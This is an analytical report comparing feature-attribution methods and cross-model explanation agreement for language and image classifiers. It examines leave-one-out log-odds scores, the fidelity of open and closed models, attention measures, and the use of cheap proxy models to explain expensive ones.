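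The choice of explainer mattered even within this one model. Switching from leave-one-out to LIME raised the flip rate by 0.155, more than twice the difference between the most and least stable decoders. The choice of cases also mattered, since BERT's leave-one-out flip rate was 0.589 on this subset and 0.413 on SST-2 as a whole.

In one medical imaging study, changing the explainer changed how the models ranked. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays and measured how much each classifier's heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning overlapped, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. The heatmaps came from two gradient-based methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++.

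| Classifier | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks first under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranks first under Grad-CAM++. The size of InceptionV3's lead depends heavily on the weighting, because tuberculosis scans are 4% of the test images but count for 53% of the average. In the paper's statistical tests, InceptionV3's lead shrinks to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead is 0.127.

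These are image models, and the two heatmaps were compared across further training rather than an edit to the input, so the result does not transfer directly to words. ResNet50V2 also came last under both methods, which suggests that a large enough gap can remain when the explainer changes. The gap between the encoders and decoders is also large and may well remain. The differences among the four decoders are much smaller and have so far been measured only with leave-one-out.

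## Attributions compared across eleven open and closed models

The gSMILE comparison included one open model, and the Workday study included no closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a later study from a team at Meta, compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The team ran leave-one-out attribution on each model and correlated the scores for every pair to learn when a researcher can study an open model and draw conclusions about a closed one. Most outside research on the internals of language models depends on this inference, which is usually untested.

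On a set of true/false reading questions, one model's sentence scores typically explained 45% of the variance in another's. Pairs that included a "closed" model agreed about as closely as pairs that didn't, although half of the models in the "closed" group have published weights.

### From two log-probabilities to one score

The difference between two candidate tokens' log-probabilities at the same position equals the difference between their raw scores, though the raw scores themselves can't be recovered from the log-probabilities an API returns.

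Before it predicts the next token, a language model has turned the text so far into a vector z, its last representation. It also has a vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The raw score of token t is the dot product z·uₜ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). To get a probability, the model raises e to that score and divides by the total over all tokens:

P(t) = exp(z·uₜ) / Σₛ exp(z·uₛ)

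Taking logarithms gives

log P(t) = z·uₜ − C, where C = log Σₛ exp(z·uₛ)

The constant C depends on every token in the vocabulary, so an analyst who sees only the 19 likeliest tokens, as in Meta's study, cannot calculate it. But C is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = (z·u_yes − C) − (z·u_no − C) = z·(u_yes − u_no)

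This difference is the log-odds, and it equals z·v, where v = u_yes − u_no. The product z·v is the projection of z onto the direction of v, multiplied by the length of v.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the raw scores are 3 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 1 for "maybe". The probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.79 and 0.11, and the log-odds are 2. If we add a fourth token with a score of 3, the two probabilities fall to 0.44 and 0.06, but the log-odds are still 2.

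The leave-one-out score of a sentence is the log-odds with the sentence minus the log-odds without it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.10, and deleting a sentence changes these to 0.50 and 0.40. The log-odds fall from ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 to ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22, so the sentence scores about 1.86. A score based on the probability of "yes" alone would be 0.30. It would still be 0.30 if "no" had stayed at 0.10 and the probability lost by "yes" had gone to irrelevant tokens, but the log-odds score would then be 0.47.

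A positive score here means the sentence favours "yes", whichever answer the model gives. In the earlier film-review example, a positive score meant the word supported the model's own answer.

Because the log-odds are a projection, so is the attribution. If deleting the sentence changes the representation by Δz, then

score = Δz·v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

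The length of v is fixed for a given model and task, so a sentence can score near zero either because removing it hardly changes the representation or because removing it changes the representation a lot, but in a direction unrelated to the answer.

The formula is exact for one pair of tokens. It is a close approximation for Meta's prompts, which call for "true" or "false", because the team added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer (such as "true", "True" and "TRUE").

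### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement, which they call "fidelity", by the squared correlation, r². It is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's, so it allows for differences in scale. These differences are large. GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30, while those of Llama 3.1 8B stay within 10 of zero. The team defines four kinds of fidelity.

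| Kind of fidelity | What goes into the correlation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | both models' log-odds for each question | log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution | both models' leave-one-out scores for each segment of the prompt | log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic | the same internal measurement in both models, for each segment | weights of both |
| Cross-level | an internal measurement in one model and the leave-one-out scores of the other | weights of one |

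The internal measurements are the length of Δz, the cosine between Δz and v, and the attention each segment receives.

Fidelity here means agreement between models and is no guarantee of faithfulness.

The main test set was BoolQ, which has 3,270 questions about short Wikipedia passages. The team deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt, including the instructions and the question, for 27,516 deletions per model. The results are medians over the 55 possible pairs of the eleven models.

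| BoolQ | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting single words | 0.168 |
| Noise floor for sentences | 0.175 |
| Noise ceiling for sentences (lowest of any pair) | 0.913 |

An r² of 0.451 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.67. The most similar pair of models reached an r² of 0.826.

The floor estimates how well two models would agree if neither responded to the sentences' content. The team shuffled one model's scores among segments that had the same role (instruction, passage or question), the same position, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left an r² of 0.175. Nearly all of it came from the question, because removing the question weakens any model's preference for the answer it had given, so the answer determines the sign of the score. For passage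 sentences alone, the floor was 0.017 and the actual agreement was 0.404, which is a better measure of agreement about evidence and only slightly below the headline figure.

The team ran each model five times to estimate the ceiling on r² for each pair. The five models it ran on its own hardware gave identical scores every time. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.953 with those of its reruns and GPT-4.1's at 0.958, so the r² between these two cannot be expected to exceed 0.953 × 0.958, or 0.913. Correcting every pair for its ceiling raises the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455, so API noise explains almost none of the disagreement between models, at least when the API returns log-probabilities.

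In some cases, changes to the hosted models affected the scores more than noise between runs did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same outputs in all five reruns, but its scores correlated at only 0.925 with those the team had collected about two months earlier.

Agreement on single words was much lower. The team sampled 10,000 word deletions per model and found a median agreement of 0.168. That is close to the floor of 0.175, but the floor applies to sentences, so the comparison doesn't show that the word scores are pure noise. Agreement fell just as steeply (from 0.399 to 0.165) among the models whose scores are exactly repeatable, so API noise doesn't explain the drop.

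A word-level r² of 0.168 is a correlation of about 0.41, which is within the range that the UCLouvain group found between copies of CamemBERT that differed only in the random seed. That group used a different attribution method and a model of a different size, so this is only a hint that much of the disagreement between model families might also appear between two training runs of one model. The Meta team did not retrain any models.

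### The same questions, split by their true answer

Prediction fidelity (0.718) is well above attribution fidelity (0.451), and the paper's original abstract concluded that models which agree on the answer "often disagree on why". But an analysis in the November 2026 revision undermines the comparison between the two numbers.

When the correct answers are a mix of "true" and "false", prediction fidelity mostly measures whether two models give the same true-or-false answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both have average log-odds of +5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, in equal numbers. Each model's log-odds vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the other model's. The covariance is 25 and each model's variance is 25 + 9 = 34, so the correlation is 25/34 = 0.74. That gives an r² of 0.54 across all the questions, but r² is zero within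 the true questions alone.

Attributions have much less of this built-in agreement. Each is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any constant that a model adds for true questions cancels out.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs where prediction is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
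| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is true, both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Answer is false, both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Splitting the questions by their true answer closes most of the gap, and keeping only those that both models answer correctly reverses it. In the last two rows, the two models give the same answer to every question by construction, so prediction fidelity measures only whether they are more confident about the same questions, and apparently they mostly aren't. Selecting on correctness also cuts off part of the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. These rows therefore don't show that models agree more about reasons than about answers.

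So the two kinds of fidelity aren't on a common scale, and the difference between 0.718 and 0.451 has no simple meaning. The attribution figure is still reliable on its own, as it hardly changes when the questions are split by answer. Prediction fidelity is also still useful for choosing between models, because the two measures rank the pairs similarly (rank correlation 0.94).

### Other benchmarks

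Chlenski and colleagues repeated the sentence test on three more benchmarks. In ANLI, a model judges whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two nouns fills a blank, and in RACE, it answers reading questions with four choices. For tasks with more than two answers, the team used the RV coefficient, which extends r² to several log-odds. RV and r² values are not comparable in size, so the table is best read across the rows.

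| Benchmark | Measure | Prediction | Attribution | Attention | Length of Δz | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | r² | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.201 |
| WinoGrande | r² | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.668 | 0.016 |
| ANLI, round 1 | RV | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.093 |
| ANLI, round 2 | RV | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.948 | 0.868 | 0.095 |
| ANLI, round 3 | RV | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
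| RACE | RV | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.777 | 0.094 |

Agreement follows much the same order everywhere. Models agree most on attention, and they agree far more on how much a deletion moves the representation than on the direction it moves. Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons, counting the BoolQ word test, but these figures again mix questions with different correct answers. The team published results split by answer only for BoolQ, where the gap shrank, so it could also shrink on the other benchmarks.

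The ANLI figures are less reliable than the BoolQ ones because the hosted models' lists of likely tokens omitted between 13.5% and 51% of the label scores, depending on the model. The team replaced the missing scores with a value slightly below the lowest one observed.

On BoolQ the team left such cases out, but also tested the effect of filling them in. The median between locally run and hosted models would have fallen from 0.404 to 0.165. A label disappears from the list when the model is nearly certain of the other label, and the filled-in value then gives that segment an extreme score whatever its real effect. For GPT-4.1, the 15% of segments with filled-in values would have accounted for 81% of the variance. Leaving them out is clearly better, although it removes the cases in which the closed model is most confident.

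A separate experiment changed the instructions instead of deleting text. The team used an automatic prompt optimiser to write ten alternative system prompts for ANLI and recorded how each one shifted the models' log-odds on 400 items. On average, the shifts in one model explained only 9% of the variance of the shifts in another. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was 0.84 for the log-odds but 0.095 for the shifts. These results may overstate the disagreement, since noise can easily obscure small shifts and the team's reruns covered only BoolQ. But they suggest that agreement about which sentences matter need not extend to other changes in the prompt.

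### Half of the "closed" models are open-weight

The median attribution fidelity on BoolQ was 0.399 among the five locally run models and 0.404 between those five and the six models that Chlenski and colleagues class as closed. Taken at face value, fidelity is no lower between open and closed models than among open models.

The appendix shows that "closed" means "reached through an API".

| Group in the study | Models |
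|---|---|
| Open, run locally | Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 8B |
| "Closed", weights published | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Closed, weights not published | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

The team says it lacked the capacity to run the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models itself. As a result, 15 of the 30 "open–closed" pairs consist of two open-weight models, and only the other 15 compare an open model with a closed one.

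The paper's closing case study pairs Qwen 14B with each hosted model. Over all questions combined, Qwen and each closed model gave their highest score to the same passage sentence 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for Qwen and each of the three hosted Llamas. API noise may explain some of the gap for the GPT models, but Gemini's scores did not change in the reruns, and it also agreed with Qwen less often than the Llamas did. Three closed models and three open ones from a single family are too few to show that openness explains the difference. If being closed does add disagreement at the sentence level, these figures suggest that it adds only a little.

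The comparison between 0.399 and 0.404 has other imbalances, with opposite effects. The smallest Qwen, whose predictions don't resemble any other model's, is in four of the ten pairs of locally run models but only six of the 30 "open–closed" pairs, so it lowers agreement more in the first group. But six of the ten locally run pairs are two sizes of Qwen, and models from the same family tend to agree slightly better (a median of 0.489, against 0.439 across families).

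Attributions from the hosted models agreed most closely with each other, with a median agreement of 0.521. Size or accuracy could easily explain this, because the hosted models are mostly larger and more capable, and all five locally run models have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

With single words, a small gap does appear, from 0.165 among the locally run models to 0.130 between them and the hosted ones. The same confounds apply.

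### Agreement on size without agreement on direction

Deleting a segment moved the representation by similar amounts in different models (0.843), but the cosine between that movement and the answer direction v was hardly similar (0.201). Part of the reason is that v is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In these models, most cosines were near zero and the largest were around 0.4. When a movement is almost perpendicular to v, a slight tilt can flip the sign of the cosine without changing the movement's length.

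Chlenski and colleagues suggest a further reason, though they did not test it directly. Training rewards models for their predictions, so it should make their representations similar in the parts that affect likely tokens and allow differences elsewhere.

Their layer-by-layer analysis of the five local models fits it reasonably well. The change was close to its final length within the first tenth of the layers, and the models largely agreed on that length from then on. The component of the change along v stayed tiny for the first half of the network and grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of the layers. Attribution fidelity stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the depth, then climbed to 0.40.

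The headline figures overstate the contrast, because much of the agreement on length comes from the layout of the prompt. Deleting an instruction moves every model's representation a great deal. When the team shuffled the lengths among segments with the same role and position, r² was still 0.681. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599 on length (with a floor of 0.046) and 0.137 on the cosine.

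Curiously, attribution fidelity for the same models and sentences was 0.394, well above the agreement on the cosine, even though the cosine is a factor in every attribution. The likely explanation is that a correlation between cosines counts every sentence equally, including those whose removal barely matters. An invented example with three sentences, taking the length of v as 1, shows how this can happen:

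| Sentence | Length of Δz, both models | Cosine, model A | Cosine, model B | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

The cosines correlate at −0.5 and the scores at 0.95. The direction differs between the models for two sentences that hardly matter, but matches for the one that does. Explanations can therefore be similar even when agreement on direction is low.

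### Why attention agrees and attributions don't

The team averaged attention weights over all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) and summed them for each segment. These sums agreed between models more closely than any other measurement in the study, with a median r² of 0.904 between two local models. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variance in another model's leave-one-out scores.

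The second number understates how well attention identifies the sentences that matter, because attention weights are never negative, whereas a leave-one-out score is positive if the sentence favours "true" and negative if it favours "false". A model may attend equally to two sentences that favour opposite answers, and an unsigned measure cannot distinguish them. A fairer test is whether attention predicts the absolute size of the scores. Attention explained 20% of the variance in absolute scores over all segments and 14% on passage sentences, or 11% after a correction for sentence length. It therefore carries a little information about which sentences matter.

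The length of Δz did considerably better. On passage sentences, its value in an open model explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of another model's scores. Chlenski and colleagues describe an "access-validity inversion", in which the measurements that require the most access to a model are the least informative about what drives its answers. The term fairly describes attention, but it seems too sweeping for the length of Δz.

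The method of combining attention weights also matters. Attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers, was almost uncorrelated with the simple average (r² of at most 0.054), though each method's results agreed well across models. None of the three methods the team tried involved training. *Jevidence* (2026) instead uses leave-one-out scores on 44,747 questions to learn how to combine attention weights, so the 0.2% is not necessarily the most that can be extracted from attention.

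The agreement extends well beyond Meta's five models. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For each of 850 documents, they calculated the average attention each token receives across all heads and all later positions, weighted by how much each head passes on from that token. They also removed the effect of a token's position.

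| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models, same document | 0.76 |
| One model and the average of the other 66 | 0.87 |
| Two models, different documents | 0.01 |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| Two sizes from the same family | 0.89 |
| Two models that differ only in the pre-training seed | 0.82 |
| Different developer, training data and tokenizer | 0.76 |

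The correlation disappears when the documents differ, so it comes from how the models respond to the particular text rather than from a general tendency such as attending to the first token. Instruction tuning seems to change the pattern less than a new seed does, but those two rows aren't strictly comparable because Maiorca and colleagues scored the seed pairs on longer passages.

Maiorca and colleagues also offer an explanation for the agreement. It relies on how far all of a model's later predictions move when the vector of one input token is nudged slightly. The size of this movement is a property of the whole network, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B it had a rank correlation of 0.635 with the attention each token received. They prove that if two models make nearly the same predictions, including when an input is nudged, and neither responds too abruptly, the sizes of these movements must be similar.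 The result doesn't depend on attention. In Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention mechanism, the movements matched the other models' attention patterns about as well as a transformer's movements did.

The proof covers only the movements. The link to attention is empirical, but it is consistent with Meta's results. Attention roughly measures how strongly each part of the text affects the predictions in general. Leave-one-out scores on BoolQ depend on whether a sentence makes one particular answer more or less likely, which attention doesn't measure.

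All these measurements come from open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can check whether attention in those companies' closed models follows the same pattern.

### When Qwen picks GPT-4o's sentence

A median over thousands of sentences hides large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues looked at where Qwen 14B, the open model that best matched GPT-4o, gave the same explanation as GPT-4o and where it didn't.

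They ranked the questions by a measure they call support. For each sentence in the passage, they took Qwen's leave-one-out score and flipped its sign if Qwen answered "false", so that a positive score always means the sentence favours Qwen's answer. Qwen's support for a question is the highest of these scores. It is high when the answer depends heavily on one sentence, and calculating it does not require GPT-4o.

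In the third of questions with the highest support, the two models had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other two-thirds. On the high-support questions, a random sentence would match GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. A fair part of the agreement on these questions can therefore be reproduced without a model.

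The pattern held for all six hosted models, with match rates of 76% to 86% on the high-support questions and 43% to 53% on the rest. Two hosted models agreed with each other at similar rates on the same questions (78% and 49%). On this measure, an open model with 14 billion parameters resembled the hosted models about as closely as they resembled one another.

It makes sense that support predicts agreement, because a sentence that accounts for the whole answer usually scores far above the second-ranked one. But selecting the third of questions on which Qwen was most confident, measured by the absolute value of its log-odds, did not raise the match rate for any of the hosted models, because a model can be very confident without relying on any single sentence.

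Qwen has limits as a stand-in for the hosted models. It answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the high-support questions. A true statement usually appears somewhere in the passage, while a false one often contradicts nothing specific and is simply absent, which deletion cannot show. Among questions that Qwen answered "false", the match on high-support questions was only 53% to 68%, depending on the hosted model.

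The other restriction, that Qwen can't be used to explain errors it doesn't make, is more serious for anyone investigating a closed model's mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen made the same error, the two models shared a top sentence on 66% to 80% of the high-support questions. When the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the figure dropped to between 40% and 49%, no better than on the low-support questions.

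### Newer models and open-ended tasks

The comparison covers only classification. With a fixed set of labels, the log-odds summarize the model's answer in one number, but free text has no equally natural summary number. Chlenski and colleagues also had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models return no log-probabilities. The three closed models they included are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer ones.

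*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) used open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to trace the actions of GPT-4.1 agents, such as cancelling a flight, back to earlier steps in the conversation. Three small models, with a language model to settle their disagreements, found the right source step for 64.5% of the audit questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model tested. A step counted as right if it matched an annotated step that reviewers had checked, so the result concerns plausibility. Liu and colleagues did not measure what GPT-4.1 would have done without that step. A small model may well find the relevant policy in a conversation whether or not the agent relied on it.

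*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests current closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, by comparing their answers with and without a user's suggestion. It checks whether models correctly report that a suggestion influenced them. It doesn't compare attributions across models, but its design shows that measuring the effect of removing part of a prompt requires only the model's answers.

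The same approach could work for Meta's comparison, at least where effects are large. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.50, the drop equals two standard deviations with about 18 sampled answers for each version of the prompt. A five-sentence passage has six versions, including the full one, so it would take about 110 calls. That would be feasible for a few hundred questions with high support, where open and hosted models agreed most. Single words usually have much smaller effects, so testing them would quickly require too many calls.

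## Explaining an expensive model with a cheap open one

A single LIME explanation can take 1,000 queries. In the Peking University study *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way would cost over $100. They propose explaining a small open-weight model instead and using the result as a proxy for the expensive model's explanation. By their measure, proxy explanations reach over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations at 9.5% of the cost.

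The Meta study found that one model's sentence scores typically explained only 45% of the variance in another's. That result and the one above can both be true, because the two teams use "fidelity" to mean different things.

### Two checks before using a proxy

The experiments covered 12 models. Five were proxies small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card: Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The other seven were the targets, made up of two closed models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and five open-weight models (three larger Qwen models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3).

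The team used LIME and Kernel SHAP, a regression-based variant of SHAP, with 1,000 altered copies of each input. The inputs were 2,210 sentences from film reviews, 1,321 multiple-choice questions in five school subjects, and 200 questions with short written answers.

Both methods fit a simple linear model g to a language model's outputs on the altered copies. Fidelity is the share of altered copies for which g predicts the label the target gives. It measures the target's own explanation if g was fitted to the target's outputs, and the proxy explanation if g was fitted to the proxy's.

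The first check runs once per task, on inputs that both models answer alike. For each input, the program calculates

d = (fidelity of the proxy explanation) − 0.9 × (fidelity of the target's own explanation)

After each new input, the program computes a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. The interval is the mean ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d, n is the number of inputs so far, and t comes from a standard statistical table. The proxy passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise the program draws another input, and a proxy with no verdict after 50 inputs also fails.

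Suppose d has an average of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After 10 inputs the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.142, so the test continues. If both stay the same, the interval after 11 inputs runs from 0.003 to 0.137, and the proxy passes.

The second check compares the proxy's answer with the target's on each input that needs an explanation. If the answers differ, the framework uses the target instead of the proxy to generate the explanation.

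Liu and colleagues compared the results of the first check with the proxies' actual fidelity. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed were in fact faithful enough (the precision), with a low of 94.1% for LIME on the short-answer questions. Of the proxies that were faithful enough, between 76% and 80% passed under LIME and 96% to 97% under Kernel SHAP (the recall). Low recall does little harm, because a user needs only one good proxy.

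Recomputing the interval after every input makes the test more lenient than its nominal 95% level, since a borderline proxy gets many chances to pass by luck. The consequences were small here because proxies that passed wrongly still reached over 89% of the target's fidelity on average.

### What the proxy saves

The total cost has three parts: the proxy explanations, the target's own explanations wherever the models disagree, and the first check. The main figure of 9.5% is for GPT-4o with the best proxy on each task, and it counts the proxy's computation as free. Including what the proxy would cost through an API raises the average to about 12.6%, with about 21% for the multiple-choice questions and 7% to 8% for the short answers.

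A proxy saves less money when the target model is cheaper. With LIME on the film reviews, using the best proxy for GPT-4o mini still cost about a third as much as explaining GPT-4o mini directly.

Using the cheap model may save nothing on small jobs, because the first check requires the target model's own explanations for up to 50 inputs. If someone wants only 50 explanations, the check could use the whole budget.

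The number of queries also depends on the explainer. Leave-one-out needs only 21 queries for a 20-word sentence, about 2% of the 1,000 LIME uses here, and it queries GPT-4o itself, so the scores describe the model being explained. It handles redundant words badly, but for short texts it is a serious alternative to a proxy.

### Closed and open targets

The appendix gives enough detail to compare closed and open targets under one proxy. The table shows LIME results for the multiple-choice questions, averaged over the five subjects, with Qwen 7B as the proxy. The proxy figures include only questions that the proxy and the target answered the same way.

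| Target | Weights | Fidelity of own explanation | Fidelity of Qwen 7B's explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 88.0% | 80.8% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 89.4% | 79.9% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | 91.0% | 82.6% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 90.3% | 81.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | open | 91.6% | 82.5% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | open | 90.5% | 82.4% | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | open | 89.6% | 82.1% | 0.92 |

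The two closed targets' own explanations have the lowest fidelity, though GPT-4o mini's are only just below Qwen 14B's. But GPT-4o's ratio is among the highest and GPT-4o mini's is the lowest, so these results don't suggest that a closed model is harder to explain by proxy. Being in the same family as the proxy didn't help much. The ratios are approximate because the targets' own figures cover all the questions, including those on which the models disagreed.

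### Two meanings of fidelity

The Meta team correlated two models' scores. The Peking University team tested whether one model's scores predict another model's labels. That test is much easier to pass, because very different scores can predict the same labels.

In an invented review containing the words "superb", "moving" and "acting", only the first two affect the result. The label is "positive" if the probability is above 0.5.

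| Words kept | Target's probability | Proxy's probability | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | negative |
| "moving" only | 0.55 | 0.70 | positive |
| "superb" only | 0.70 | 0.55 | positive |
| both | 0.95 | 0.95 | positive |

The target's scores are 0.40 for "superb", 0.25 for "moving" and 0 for "acting". The proxy's are 0.25, 0.40 and 0. The proxy explanation predicts the target's label for every altered copy, so its fidelity is 100%, but it wrongly ranks "moving" above "superb". The squared correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.52, close to the Meta median.

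In the real data, Qwen 14B's own Kernel SHAP explanations predicted its labels on world history questions 70.8% of the time, while GPT-4o's explanations predicted the same labels 76.3% of the time. Another model's explanations can therefore do better on this measure than a model's own, so a high value does not show that the attribution scores came from the model being explained.

Fidelity may be high even when the word scores are uninformative. If 80% of the altered copies keep the original label, an explanation that scores every word zero and always predicts that label would have a fidelity of 80%. Liu and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the proxies' success comes from the word scores.

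Leaving out questions on which the two models disagree also raises the fidelity scores considerably. On chemistry questions, Qwen 7B's LIME explanations for GPT-4o had a fidelity of 58.6% over all questions and 73.4% over those with matching answers. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4%. Some of the rise is automatic, because if the proxy answers A and the target answers B, the proxy explanation will predict A for many lightly altered copies of the question that the target still labels B.

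In the Meta results, agreement between scores also rose when Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly. Even then, the median r² was at most 0.56, so the scores were far from interchangeable.

### How far two models' scores can differ

Simple algebra shows why similar outputs do not guarantee similar scores. Let f be the target's probability for some answer and f′ the proxy's. Let x be the original text and x₋ the text without one word. The two leave-one-out scores are

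s = f(x) − f(x₋) and s′ = f′(x) − f′(x₋)

Subtracting one from the other and regrouping gives

s − s′ = [f(x) − f′(x)] − [f(x₋) − f′(x₋)]

If the models differ by at most e on both texts, each bracket lies between −e and e, so the scores differ by at most 2e.

With e = 0.05, the models' probabilities never differ by more than five percentage points. If removing a word lowers the target's probability from 0.90 to 0.86, the word's score is 0.04 for the target, but its score for the proxy could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.14. It would be −0.06 if the proxy's probability rose from 0.85 to 0.91, and the word would then appear in the proxy explanation as evidence against the answer.

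The sign is certain to match only if the target's score is larger than 2e, or 0.10 here. The order of two words is also certain to match if the gap between their scores exceeds 2e, because f(x) cancels and the gap depends only on the two shortened texts. In the film review at the start of this report, "superb" led "moving" by 0.02, so a proxy would have to stay within 0.01 of the target to guarantee the same top word.

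These are worst cases. The proxy's error affects a word's score only if it changes when the word is removed. If the proxy's probability is 0.05 too high both with and without the word, the errors cancel and the two models give the same score.

Neither of the framework's checks limits e. Two models that give "positive" a probability of 0.95 and 0.55 agree on the label but are 0.40 apart, so their scores could differ by as much as 0.80. Measuring e directly does not save queries for leave-one-out, because it requires querying the target on the same texts needed to compute the target's own scores.

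The bound also applies to log-odds, which the Meta team used, if e is measured in log-odds. Log-odds magnify small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, so models with nearly identical probabilities can have quite different log-odds scores.

### The theory of changing the model

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a general version of this bound that covers leave-one-out, Shapley values and several related methods.

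A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a word over many subsets of the other words. If the models are within e of each other on every subset, each of those effects differs between the models by at most 2e, and so does the average. This condition is stricter than the earlier one, which required the models to be within e of each other on only two texts.

For a text with d words, the bound on all the scores together is

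√[(s₁ − s′₁)² + … + (s_d − s′_d)²] ≤ 2e√d

This follows from the bound for one word, since each of the d squared differences is at most (2e)², so they sum to at most 4e²d. With six words and e = 0.05, the total distance is at most about 0.24. The theorem gives no fixed constant for LIME, whose behaviour depends on its weights and other settings. It also does not account for the sampling noise in LIME and Kernel SHAP.

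The important condition is that e must hold for the altered texts. Two models may agree on every normal sentence and still react differently to fragments like "superb finale slow". Lin and colleagues express this with a quantity Q, the probability that an altered input falls in the region where the models stay within e of each other. If no output is larger than B in size, then the models' average outputs after removing some features differ by at most

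e × Q + 2B × (1 − Q)

With e = 0.05, B = 1 and Q = 0.9, this limit is 0.245, almost five times e. If Q is zero, the limit is 2, which is too large to be useful for probabilities. Agreement on a benchmark of ordinary texts is therefore weak evidence that two models have similar attributions.

One remedy is to replace a removed word with words that plausibly fit the rest of the sentence, and average over them. The altered texts then remain realistic, so the two models only need to agree on realistic texts. However, this weakens the guarantee that the explanation will be stable under small edits to the input, because an edit can change which replacements are plausible as well as how the model responds to the text. The removal method that best keeps an explanation stable across models may therefore make it less stable when the wording changes.

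Lin and colleagues infer that attributions should change little when a model is accurately distilled or quantized. For this to hold, the new model's outputs must stay close to the original's on altered inputs, which is a stronger requirement than an unchanged score on a test set. They caution that their bounds are often far too pessimistic, and they tested the bounds with tabular and image data, not with language models.

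### Using proxy explanations to edit prompts

Liu and colleagues also ran two tests of whether proxy explanations are useful in practice. Both used prompts containing worked examples for GPT-4o to imitate, and each example received a score.

In the first test, the team deleted the lowest-scoring examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. The table shows the share of examples they could delete, averaged over eight tasks.

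| How the team chose examples to delete | Share deleted |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.9% |
| LLMLingua, an existing compression method | 50.3% |
| AttnComp, a method based on the proxy's attention | 50.6% |
| Proxy explanations | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o's own explanations | 60.5% |

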